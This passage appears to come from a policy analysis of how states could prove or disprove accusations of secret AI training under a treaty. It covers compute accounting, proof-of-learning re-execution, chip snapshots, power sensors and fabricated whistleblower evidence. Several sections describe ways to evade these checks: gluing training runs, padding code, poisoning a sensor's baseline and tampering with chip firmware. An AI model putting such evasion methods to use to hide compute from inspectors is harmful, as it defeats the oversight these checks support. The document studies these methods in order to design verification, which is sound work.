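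The value of t_min is partly a political choice. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every conceivable way of hiding a training run as proof that monitoring is inadequate.

Daley writes that inspectors checking the size of a training run might ask about chip inventories, wiring, usage, network traffic and the job itself. They could learn from the answers how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company trains its models.

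Better monitoring technology might let inspectors see less, but Daley argues that it can also make this problem worse, because the AI tools that detect a forbidden run can extract other information from the same data. Even a series of short reports confirming compliance could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring records, and keep them to analyse later with better AI. The monitored state anticipates this and releases less data. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other side demands more access.

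Daley does not estimate how much such reports would reveal. Rivals can already buy satellite images and read job advertisements, so they would gain only the information that the reports add to these sources. One annual statement could add little, while hourly power readings from every chip could add a lot.

### Why an innocent state might refuse

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as their example of a state that refused access without having weapons to hide. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, planning to resume them after sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspections, especially of presidential palaces and of the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his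 refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

Many people have explained Iraq's behaviour as a bluff to deter Iran, but Coe and Vaynman reject this, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz. On either account, Iraq's refusal did not mean that it had the weapons.

An accused state's best data center might hold an unreleased commercial model and also do work for its intelligence services. Letting inspectors examine the jobs could clear the state of a forbidden run while exposing both. How guilty a refusal looks depends on how often innocent states would refuse. Let p be the probability of guilt before the refusal and r the probability that an innocent state refuses, and assume that a guilty state always does. After a refusal, the probability of guilt is

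p / (p + (1 − p)r).

If an accused state has a 30% chance of being guilty, and a guilty state would always refuse inspection, the effect of a refusal depends on how many innocent states would also refuse. If one in ten would, a refusal raises the probability of guilt to 81%. If nine in ten would, it rises only to 32%. The more widely governments accept that AI inspections expose secrets, the less a refusal should count as evidence of guilt. But a guilty state could then refuse without raising much suspicion.

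*Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions one response, which is to presume that a state that won't cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This would stop cheaters from hiding behind secrecy. But it would also let a rival accuse a state of using its most sensitive data center for a forbidden run, forcing the state to either reveal what is inside or be penalized.

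### Checks that answer only yes or no

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for checking compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections of its own sites. Coe and Vaynman write that, for the final treaty, it devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that left.

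For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a sealed classifier next to the chips that reported only whether they were training a model. Both governments would have to trust the device, and it would have to keep the raw measurements inside. Gargiulo and Kulp's result suggests that the classification can work on one chip in a laboratory, but building a sealed device that withstands a determined state is a much larger project.

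Another approach is to check the computation without disclosing it. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, uses cryptography to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a company could use one to prove that a job stayed below a threshold while keeping its code and weights secret. According to Daley, researchers have measured and reduced what monitors learn in six limited verification tasks, but have not shown that this works across a whole treaty system facing a hostile state.

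Devices called network taps could instead copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that engineers still need to design suitable taps or identify existing ones, and that the strongest versions require new hardware around the chips.

Some checks must run in a place that neither side controls alone. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have verified. The accused state could send encrypted records there for agreed software to examine, and only the verdict would leave. The scheme also needs special verification hardware in ordinary data centers. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate uses pessimistic assumptions, such as that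 developers can easily spread training over many sites.

Daley calls the property that all these systems need **filterability**. The system must separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers it unproven that monitoring AI chips can achieve this against a hostile state.

Even yes-or-no answers leak information if inspectors can keep asking. Twenty such answers can single out one of about a million possibilities, so inspectors who could choose the threshold each time could work out the size of a secret run almost exactly. A treaty would therefore need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors ask them.

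## How could an accused state show that a past training run did not happen?

Suppose that in October a rival government presents an engineer who alleges that his country used a declared data center with 100,000 H100s for a forbidden training run in March. The accused state denies it, but how much it can show depends mostly on who was keeping records in March.

### If only the state kept records

The state can hand over its electricity bills, operating logs and chip inventory, and let inspectors interview its staff. Even if all of this evidence is genuine, it could fail to persuade anyone.

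The electricity bill can rule out only a very large run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy all 100,000 of the site's chips for about 29 days, so if the site drew half its usual power that month, the run probably didn't happen. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1% of the chips for the same time, and nobody could detect that in a monthly bill. If the state owns the utility, the accuser can also say that someone falsified the bill.

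Logs are more detailed. In the audits that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes for cloud companies, auditors would use allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics to work out how much computing each customer received:

FLOP = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Those audits look for customers who break the rules, but here the accused state keeps the records. Making the bills, storage records and customers' invoices match an edited log takes time, but the state has had seven months to do it, though it can't alter an invoice that a customer abroad has kept.

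The state could also try to show what its chips were computing instead. If it saved the data and models from its lawful jobs in March, other governments could repeat parts of those jobs and confirm the results. That would show that somebody did the work, but not that these chips did it in March, because the state could have done it in January and changed the dates.

A state can guard against the charge that it altered its records later by publishing a hash of them every week. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model, Shavit (2023) suggests that companies publish hashed records of their large training runs. He points out that this would not prove that they hadn't trained other models.

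An accused state could let inspectors interview its AI developers, since many people work on a large model. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Employees could all agree to lie, but they might struggle to do it convincingly. The accuser will reply that the state chose whom to send. Inspectors can partly address this by picking names from publications and social media, and by checking that each person knows what someone in that job should know. It is harder to answer an accuser who says that a small, loyal team did the work and told nobody.

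The chip inventory doesn't help against this charge, since nobody disputes that the chips exist.

Several weak checks can add up to stronger evidence. If a guilty state had a 20% chance of slipping up on each of four checks (the bill, the logs, the repeated jobs and the interviews), and the slips were independent, the checks together would catch it 59% of the time. If a state passed all four, a 30% suspicion of it would fall to about 15%. But a government that forges its logs carefully probably also coaches its staff carefully, so the real improvement would be smaller.

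### Accounting for every chip-hour

A treaty could instead require joint record-keeping from the start, so that the state's compute accounting rests on more than its own word. Scher and Thiergart would have a data center show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours left over for a violation, a chip-hour being one chip running for one hour. For the data center in the example, a year of accounting would go like this:

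1. **Count the chip-hours.** Inspectors count the chips, and sealed meters record when they are running. Over a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours.
2. **Declare the work.** The state lists every training run, chatbot service and simulation. It keeps the code, the data and the intermediate results, and gives inspectors hashes of them, so that it can't rewrite them later.
3. **Re-execute random portions.** Inspectors choose parts of the declared work at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.
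4. **Compare the totals.** Inspectors work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and subtract this from the total.

The simplest formula for the last step is

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization).

An H100 with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilization performs about 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP per hour. If the state declares work totalling 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, that work accounts for 833 million chip-hours and leaves 43 million, or about 5% of the total, unexplained.

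Re-execution of a training run uses a method that computer scientists call proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model every k steps. Inspectors pick two neighbouring saved copies, start from the earlier one, and train for k steps on the recorded data. They then check that their result W′ is close to the developer's later copy W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

Inspectors need the tolerance ε because two runs of the same training steps on the same kind of chip drift slightly apart. For a chatbot, they would rerun a random sample of users' questions.

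The number of portions they need to check depends on how much the state is hiding. Suppose it invents 5% of its declared work to cover for a forbidden run, and an invented portion always fails the check. Checking 60 random portions then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was invented. If the state is hiding a run of only 10^24 FLOP, the invented share is below 0.1%, and a 95% chance of finding an invented portion takes about 3,600 checks.

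Invented work might sometimes pass inspection, however. Researchers have published attacks that fooled the original proof-of-learning checks. Baker and colleagues describe "glueing", in which a developer joins pieces of different runs and presents them as one. A random sample will usually miss the few places where the pieces meet, so inspectors also need a test that takes little compute and can check the whole record for sudden jumps. A state could also account for chip-hours it used on something else by declaring the same job twice, or by padding its code with calculations it never carries out. Baker and colleagues propose a defence against each attack, but consider padding the hardest to catch.

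One of the better defences is to require the developer to train on the data in a random order, because several attacks need a carefully chosen order. This does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during training.

These loopholes also weaken an honest state's defence, because an accuser only has to show that the check might have missed records that were glued together, not that the state glued any.

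### Snapshots from the chips

Compute accounting grew out of Shavit's 2023 proposal that chips keep a record, so that inspectors could examine a chip and find out whether it had been used in a forbidden training run.

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software pauses it at random moments, copies that piece to storage the owner controls, and saves a hash of the copy where the owner can't alter it. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

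The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, containing its settings, its data in the order used, and saved copies of the model. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce the part of the weights that matches it and a transcript of the training that led to those weights. Inspectors check the transcript by rerunning parts of it. If they accept it, they can use it to determine how many FLOP the run used.

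Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Let d again be the chance that a search catches a forbidden run, and let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot. The number of chips they need is

s = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − q).

Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days and chips running at full speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then occupy about 390 chips for 30 days. In a stock of 100,000 chips, q is about 0.37%, and inspectors would need to examine about 630 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, they would need to examine only five or six.

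If a state passed such a search, a 30% suspicion would fall to about 4%, a much larger drop than its own bills and logs could be expected to produce. A snapshot taken before the run crosses the limit doesn't show a violation, so these figures apply to a run that goes on to twice the limit. Catching smaller violations would require sampling more chips.

Shavit calculates that, for runs of about 10^25 FLOP, roughly 230 inspectors could cover a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer inspectors than the International Atomic Energy Agency employs. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the job would take about ten times as many.

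All this depends on nobody tampering with the chip's software while the chip sits in the suspect's building. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, and relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 also lacked the necessary features. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to detect on the chip whether it was training a model or doing other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the state allowed inspectors to monitor, so an accuser could still claim that the run happened on others.

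### Sensors, taps and trusted clusters

Baker and colleagues put much of the monitoring equipment outside the chips, partly because they doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the technology that it and AMD use to protect computations. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion, whereas an external device can be attached to chips already in use.

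They propose network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, and power sensors, which help inspectors estimate how much computing the chips did.

Inspectors would analyse the measurements in a trusted cluster, similar to the jointly verified data center that Harack and colleagues propose. The verifying side supplies and guards the computers, while the accused state controls the building around them and everything that leaves it.

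Of these devices, the sensors have been tested most recently. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its activity. Kimpson recorded the permitted work and flagged whatever didn't resemble it. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on examples of forbidden work, which left them weak against tricks they had not seen. Gargiulo and Kulp's first classifier caught only 48–88% of a light form of training that they had diluted with other work, although a second test brought this back to at least 98%.

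This method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, sensors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them together.

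The method also relies on a recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm's threshold, the sensor stopped detecting one kind of disguised training altogether. It gave no sign of trouble and still passed a test with undisguised training. An accuser could therefore claim that the state had slipped 90 seconds of training into the recording on the day the inspectors installed the sensor.

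Network taps are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would record all of a cluster's traffic for later checking. Counting the chips is much easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as deployable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

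| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | An established method from other treaties | Cover between visits |
| Snapshots saved by the chip | A design, and limited open-source software for certifying what a chip ran | Chips that can resist their owner |
| Re-execution | Small experiments, including successful attacks | Reliable defences against new attacks |
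| Power sensors | Tests on single chips | Tests on a cluster whose owner is trying to cheat |
| Network taps | Designs | Hardware for tapping all the traffic between chips |
| Trusted cluster | Proposals | A working cluster that rival states accept |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development, though they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

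Someone also has to keep the records until an accusation is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month on ordinary solid-state drives would add on the order of 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it, assuming a large model running on H100s rented at $2 an hour. Storing the data for a year would cost about twelve times as much, which is still only around 0.2% of the processing cost.

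Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Chatbot conversations may include medical or legal secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data only briefly, perhaps for days, when the checks find nothing wrong. If someone made an accusation in October about a training run in March, the state would have deleted the evidence long before. It would still have the inspectors' verdict from March, which governments that took part in the inspection would find hard to disown, but nobody could check that verdict against the engineer's new details.

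### How much unexplained computing is too much?

In the example, 5% of the chip-hours were unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, 100,000 H100s deliver about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so 5% of their capacity is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for six training runs of 10^25 FLOP. A state could therefore explain 95% of its chip-hours and still be unable to rule out the accusation.

Let C be the capacity of the chips over the period, u the unexplained share and L the treaty's limit. The accounts rule out a forbidden run only if

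u × C < L.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At a constant speed, the 100,000 chips in the example would take 1,000 times as long to reach the highest limit as the lowest.

| Limit (FLOP) | Largest unexplained share that rules out a forbidden run | Runs of that size that fit into 5% |
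|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 79% | None |
| 10^26 | 8% | None |
| 10^25 | 0.8% | 6 |
| 10^24 | 0.08% | 63 |

If a state were accused of a 10^27 FLOP training run, even rough records of its computing use would clear it. For a 10^24 FLOP run, it would have to account for more than 99.9% of its computing. The unexplained share, less than 0.1%, would be smaller than the 1–2% by which the cluster's speed varied with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

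A whole country is harder to clear than one data center because the unexplained computation at each site adds up. If the same 5% were unexplained across two million H100s, the total would exceed even 10^27 FLOP.

The unexplained remainder overstates the opportunity to cheat. Forty-three million chip-hours could mean that nobody can explain what 5,000 chips did for a whole year, which would be serious, or they could be short gaps spread across all 100,000 chips, which would be of little use for training a model. Meters that record when each server was busy would help inspectors tell the two apart, so inspectors should ask for the pattern of the missing chip-hours as well as the total.

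The remainder also depends on the utilization that inspectors assume, which Baker and colleagues report can range from below 1% to around 90%. Suppose inspectors use 50% in the formula instead of 40%, in case the state has found a way to run its chips more efficiently. The same declared work of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP now accounts for only 667 million chip-hours and leaves 209 million unexplained. At 50% utilization, those would be enough for about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 38 runs of 10^25 FLOP. If the state actually ran its chips at 40%, most of the unexplained chip-hours result from the inspectors' cautious assumption.

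But the inspectors are right to worry. If they assume 40% and the state secretly achieves 50%, it can do all its declared work in 667 million chip-hours, spend the other 209 million on a forbidden run, and show them a remainder of only 5%. An inefficient honest state's accounts would look identical, so whichever figure the inspectors choose, they will either raise false alarms about inefficient honest states or miss efficient cheats.

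Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization engineers can achieve in practice, rather than a theoretical maximum, and helping states reach it, with compensation if necessary. They also suggest comparing the chips' power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. An unexpected pattern might reveal that a state had found a more efficient method. An honest state that couldn't reach the assumed utilization could point to a pattern that fits its slower methods.

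The remainder would also shrink if fewer chips needed accounting for. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to train efficiently across groups. If 80,000 of the 100,000 chips were restricted like this, a 5% remainder on the other 20,000 would come to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would still have to watch for restricted chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere.

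Baker and colleagues' methods are for runs that use thousands of chips for several months, and they do not claim to be able to police small runs. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below the scale their methods are meant for.

Whether an honest state can clear itself depends on the treaty it signs. It could do so if the treaty set a high compute limit and records were kept from the first day. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and today's methods, it probably couldn't, even with inspectors on site all year.

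### When the charge is a hidden cluster

Accounting for known chips does not answer a charge that the state has a secret cluster elsewhere. If the accuser names a site, a prompt visit can settle the charge for that building. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access.

If the accuser names no site, the state needs a complete record of where chips went after they left the factory. Shavit proposes a directory that lists the owner of every advanced chip by serial number. Each company that handles a chip on its way from factory to data center would sign for it, and the last to sign would be responsible if it went missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They also think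 a secret factory could not make such chips today.

With a directory, random checks become strong evidence. Inspectors pick serial numbers, and the state has to produce those chips. Suppose the directory lists a million chips in the country, and the state has diverted enough of them to a secret site to perform 10^26 FLOP within two years. That would take about 4,000 H100s. Inspectors who asked to see 750 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the state couldn't produce. If the state produced all 750, the accuser would have to explain where the secret cluster's chips came from.

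This argument is much weaker for a run of 10^24 FLOP. Forty H100s could finish such a run in two years, so inspectors would need to check about 75,000 chips to reach the same confidence. The state could also avoid registered chips. Baker and colleagues note that 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, and nobody proposes to track every gaming card. The cards' slow connections make them poorly suited to a large run, but they might be good enough for a small one.

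Random checks also can't find chips that were never in the directory, such as those smuggled before the treaty. But if the treaty body had registered every new chip from the first day, the accuser would have to claim that the secret cluster used chips made before then.

### Acting on inconclusive findings

In most of these cases, inspectors could only estimate how likely it is that the training run happened. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that become more burdensome as the doubt grows.

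Inspectors would begin by asking for clarification. The state might explain that the 43 million chip-hours are missing because a faulty network switch left thousands of chips waiting, and show the inspectors the repair invoices. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts for such exchanges, so that governments can deal with a puzzling reading before anyone makes a public accusation.

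If the explanation didn't satisfy the inspectors, they would investigate March more closely. They could re-execute much more of the work declared for that month, examine more chips and interview more of the people who worked at the site then. Even a false allegation from an engineer is useful here because it narrows the search to one month, and checking one month thoroughly takes far less work than checking two years to the same standard. But this works only if the state still has its records from March.

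Next, inspectors could ask for more intrusive access, such as using equipment that reports more than a yes or no, or reading some of the state's code themselves. This could settle the question, but it would expose secrets that a rival may have wanted all along.

In an extreme case, investigators could ask the state to switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. At $2 per chip-hour, a pause would cost the owner of 100,000 H100s about $4.8 million a day. A pause makes sense if a run may still be under way. If the alleged run ended in March, a pause in October could only prevent another one.

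Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, or penalties that apply only with some probability, for violations that nobody can prove. Without them, a state could split one large violation into a series of small, ambiguous ones and never be penalized. But an honest state with inefficient chips can produce the same ambiguous readings year after year, so the treaty body would need to know how often honest states fail the test before it imposed such a penalty.

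## How easily can an accusation of hidden AI training be invented and made to look real?

An accusation like the engineer's could lead to months of inspections for the accused state, and cost it millions of dollars a day if it had to switch off its chips. Inventing the engineer could cost far less. To make him believable, a rival would need a person who could plausibly have worked at the organisation, documents that appear to come from inside it, and details that outsiders don't know.

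Generative AI has helped most with forging documents. Someone who worked on a secret training run might bring out job logs, an internal report or a photograph of a staff badge, and AI tools can produce fakes of these in minutes. A fake source would still find it difficult to persuade an experienced interviewer face to face, but a government can keep its source out of sight by saying that he would be in danger, as governments with genuine sources also do.

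### The delivery-app hoax

In early January 2026, a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food-delivery company of giving its drivers a "desperation score" and hiding the best-paid orders from those who scored high. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the journalist Casey Newton describes investigating the story, which he found plausible because delivery companies had taken drivers' tips and evaded regulators before.

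Newton asked the poster for proof of working for the company and received a photograph of an Uber Eats badge. The next morning the poster sent an 18-page technical paper on the scoring system, full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" on every page. The paper fooled Newton at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

Fairly ordinary checks exposed the hoax:

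- Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect a watermark that Google embeds in images from its AI tools. Gemini answered that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the image.
- A former ride-sharing engineer found mistakes in the paper. Companies run experiments and write narrow reports on them, he explained, and they don't put sinister plans in writing.
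- The paper supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including some that had nothing to do with the scoring system.
- The poster could not point to a colleague who would talk. When Newton asked for his name and LinkedIn profile, he said goodbye, and he later deleted his account.

The Verge contacted the poster separately and received a badge that read "Uber Eats" rather than "Uber", according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026). Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the story. DoorDash's chief executive said he would fire anyone who tolerated such a practice (Pringle, *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim*, 2026).

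Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found such a paper credible, largely because it would have taken so long to make. A forger can now produce one in minutes, but checking it still takes a reporter's time and an expert's help. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now swamp reporters with evidence just good enough to need checking. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem, and they would be less free than reporters to ignore a document.

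The poster made careless mistakes and used a tool that marks its output, so his failure is weak evidence that an intelligence agency would fail. Mantzarlis assumed he was only a prankster. The exposure also relied on someone who knew the industry. Most people who could tell a real training log from a nonsensical one work for AI developers, so a treaty body would have to find experts whom both the accuser and the accused trust.

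### Storm-1516's staged whistleblowers

Governments have more resources than a prankster, and Russia's appears to have been staging whistleblowers since 2023. Microsoft uses the name Storm-1516 for a Russian influence operation that spreads invented scandals. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that Microsoft considers it a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known troll factory. The US Treasury has sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which may produce Storm-1516's content.

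The fullest catalogue comes from VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. It analysed 77 operations between August 2023 and 5 March 2025 and concluded that their main aim was to discredit the Ukrainian government. According to the full French text, published by VIGINUM's parent body, the SGDSN, 45 operations began on throwaway social media accounts, which the operators used to present supposed whistleblowers who claimed to have compromising information. VIGINUM estimates that the operators recruited people for more than half of the 77 operations to record voice-overs, play whistleblowers or act in staged scenes. From February 2024 they also used AI to generate faces and voices, so a fake whistleblower no longer had to hide his face.

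The SGDSN text includes these examples:

| Date | Staged evidence | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A woman who claims to work at Cartier in New York says that Ukraine's first lady spent over $1 million there | Fact-checkers identified her as, apparently, a student who had lived in St Petersburg |
| November 2023 | "Jules Vincent", a freelance journalist, says that President Zelensky plans to bury toxic waste in Ukraine | Several news organisations confirmed that he was fictitious |
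| July 2024 | An invoice for a €4.5 million Bugatti bears the name of Ukraine's first lady | The invoice contained numerous inconsistencies |
| October 2024 | A man says that Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice president, assaulted him at school in 1997 | The school did have a pupil of that name, but reporters found signs that the operators had copied his face |

Some of these whistleblowers had backgrounds prepared in advance. The X account of "Jules Vincent" dated from 2018 but began posting about the environment twelve days before his video appeared. But many of the actors in the French and English videos had strong Eastern European accents, and most just read out a text.

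Spreading the stories cost little. One X account's owner admitted being paid $100 to post a video claiming that Haitians were voting illegally in the United States. The news site The South African acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish a story claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. These payments are only part of an operation's cost, which also includes actors, servers and staff that VIGINUM does not estimate.

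The operation was still running in October 2026. Two videos on X accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual assault, and one got about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The man in the videos claimed to be a former pupil. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, judged them very probably fake because of unnatural facial movements and mismatches between picture and sound, according to Steinfeld's *US-Midterms*.

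Another video attributed invented claims about Sherrod Brown, a Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, to his former intern Haya Akbik, using her real name and photograph. She told the Associated Press that the claims were completely false, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026). A fabricator who uses a real person's identity risks a public denial from that person, but a denial would offer less protection in a treaty dispute. Akbik could speak freely, but if the supposed whistleblower were an engineer in the accused country, the accuser could say that his government had forced him to deny the claims.

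A false story can do damage before it is exposed. JD Vance, the US vice president, repeated one of Storm-1516's stories, according to the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). An election hoax has to last only until the polls close, while an accusation against a treaty party would have to survive an investigation lasting months. A rival could shorten the time its accusation has to last by making it just before a vote on ratifying or renewing the treaty.

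This evidence doesn't show how often forgeries succeed, because VIGINUM could count only the operations it had detected, which excludes any forgery that everybody still believes. Storm-1516 also targets the general public, who have no access to the evidence, whereas a treaty body could interview the source and inspect the site.

### Details that others can check

Investigators can check the details of an insider's account against several kinds of evidence, though each check can mislead them:

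| Detail | What investigators can compare it with | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source's name and job | Staff lists, publications, former colleagues | The accused employer keeps the staff list and could remove a name |
| Internal names of teams and projects | What other employees say, earlier leaks | A forger may have read the same leaks |
| The building, the dates and the number of chips | Satellite images, utility records, a site visit | A genuine witness may misremember |
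| A copy of a log or report | Hashes that the accused published earlier | A cheating state may have published hashes of false logs |

A published hash can show that a leaked document is real, but it can't show that one is fake. Suppose the accused state has published a hash of its logs every week, and a source leaks what it says is a log from March. If the log's hash matches the published one, the log is the file that the state had in March, and the state can't call it a forgery. If the hashes don't match, the source may have made the log up, but it could also be real, because a state that carried out a forbidden run would have hashed a clean log instead of the real one.

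How much a detailed account should persuade depends on how well a fabricator could have guessed or looked up the details. Let h be the probability that a genuine insider gets a given detail right, and f the probability that a fabricator does. If investigators check n independent details and all are correct, then

odds of a genuine account after the checks = odds before × (h / f)^n.

Suppose investigators initially give the account a 10% chance of being genuine. A genuine insider gets each detail right 98% of the time, and a fabricator relying on public information does so 80% of the time. If ten details all turn out to be correct, the probability that the account is genuine rises to about 46%, even though a fabricator would have had only about an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

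Now suppose the fabricator works for an intelligence agency that has stolen the company's staff directory and internal messages, and gets each detail right 95% of the time. He has a 60% chance of passing all ten checks, and passing them raises the probability that the allegation is genuine to only about 13%. Checking inside details therefore works well against pranksters but poorly against the rival states most likely to plant an allegation.

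Such thefts do happen. Helen Toner, who leads a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, described two in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information on how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large amounts of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. An agency can also mix forgeries into material like this. Newton recalls that Russian military intelligence did so in 2017, when it leaked real and fake emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign.

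A vague story is hard to disprove, but it has no details that investigators can check, so the probability that it is true stays at 10% however long they investigate. Other governments have no reason to believe it except their trust in the accuser. Some accounts include details that only the accused can check, such as the code name of a project. If the accused denies them, other governments have only its word. Investigators should give most weight to details that someone independent can confirm, such as a delivery that a foreign supplier remembers.

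Evidence that is expensive to produce also deserves more weight. Logs and reports cost almost nothing to fake, but a working model takes real computation. At the speed and price assumed earlier ($2 per chip-hour), a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million. A rival government could afford to train a small model and attribute it to someone else, so even a model file would not prove an accusation about a small run.

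### Do protection and rewards attract false reports?

A treaty body that relied on reports from insiders would want to protect them and perhaps pay them. Companies and regulators already do both, and critics have long worried that this encourages people to lie.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested the effect of protecting whistleblowers in a laboratory experiment based on a formal model of fraud inside a company. Participants reported more misconduct when whistleblowers were protected, as the model predicted. The model also predicted that protection would expose more misconduct and lead fewer people to commit it, but neither happened.

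The 2017 version of *Whistle-Blower Protection* compares "belief-based" protection, which is easy to get because it depends on what the employee believed, with "fact-based" protection, which sets a stricter test. Belief-based protection brought in more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Fact-based protection reduced these effects. In the 2020 version, the researchers more cautiously write that false claims and less informative reports are not the only reasons protection failed to improve detection.

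Fact-based protection would be hard to use in an AI treaty. An engineer who honestly reports a training run may be unable to prove that it happened, for the same reasons that his government can't prove it didn't, and would then lose his protection. A planted source needs that protection less, because the government that sent him can look after him. The experiment also involved company employees, so it is at best indirect evidence about a government that lies to gain an advantage.

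The main theoretical result on rewards comes from Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*. In their model, the reward, the punishment for fraudulent reports and the standard of proof in court have to balance. If whistleblowers face severe retaliation, honest people need a larger reward to speak, so the punishment for lying must also be tougher. They conclude that reward programmes are not viable where courts are imprecise, protection is imperfect or the punishment for false reports is mild.

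A simplified inequality shows why the punishment matters. Let s be the chance that a false report succeeds, G the gain if it does, x the chance that the liar is caught and punished, F the punishment and c the cost of making the report. Lying pays if

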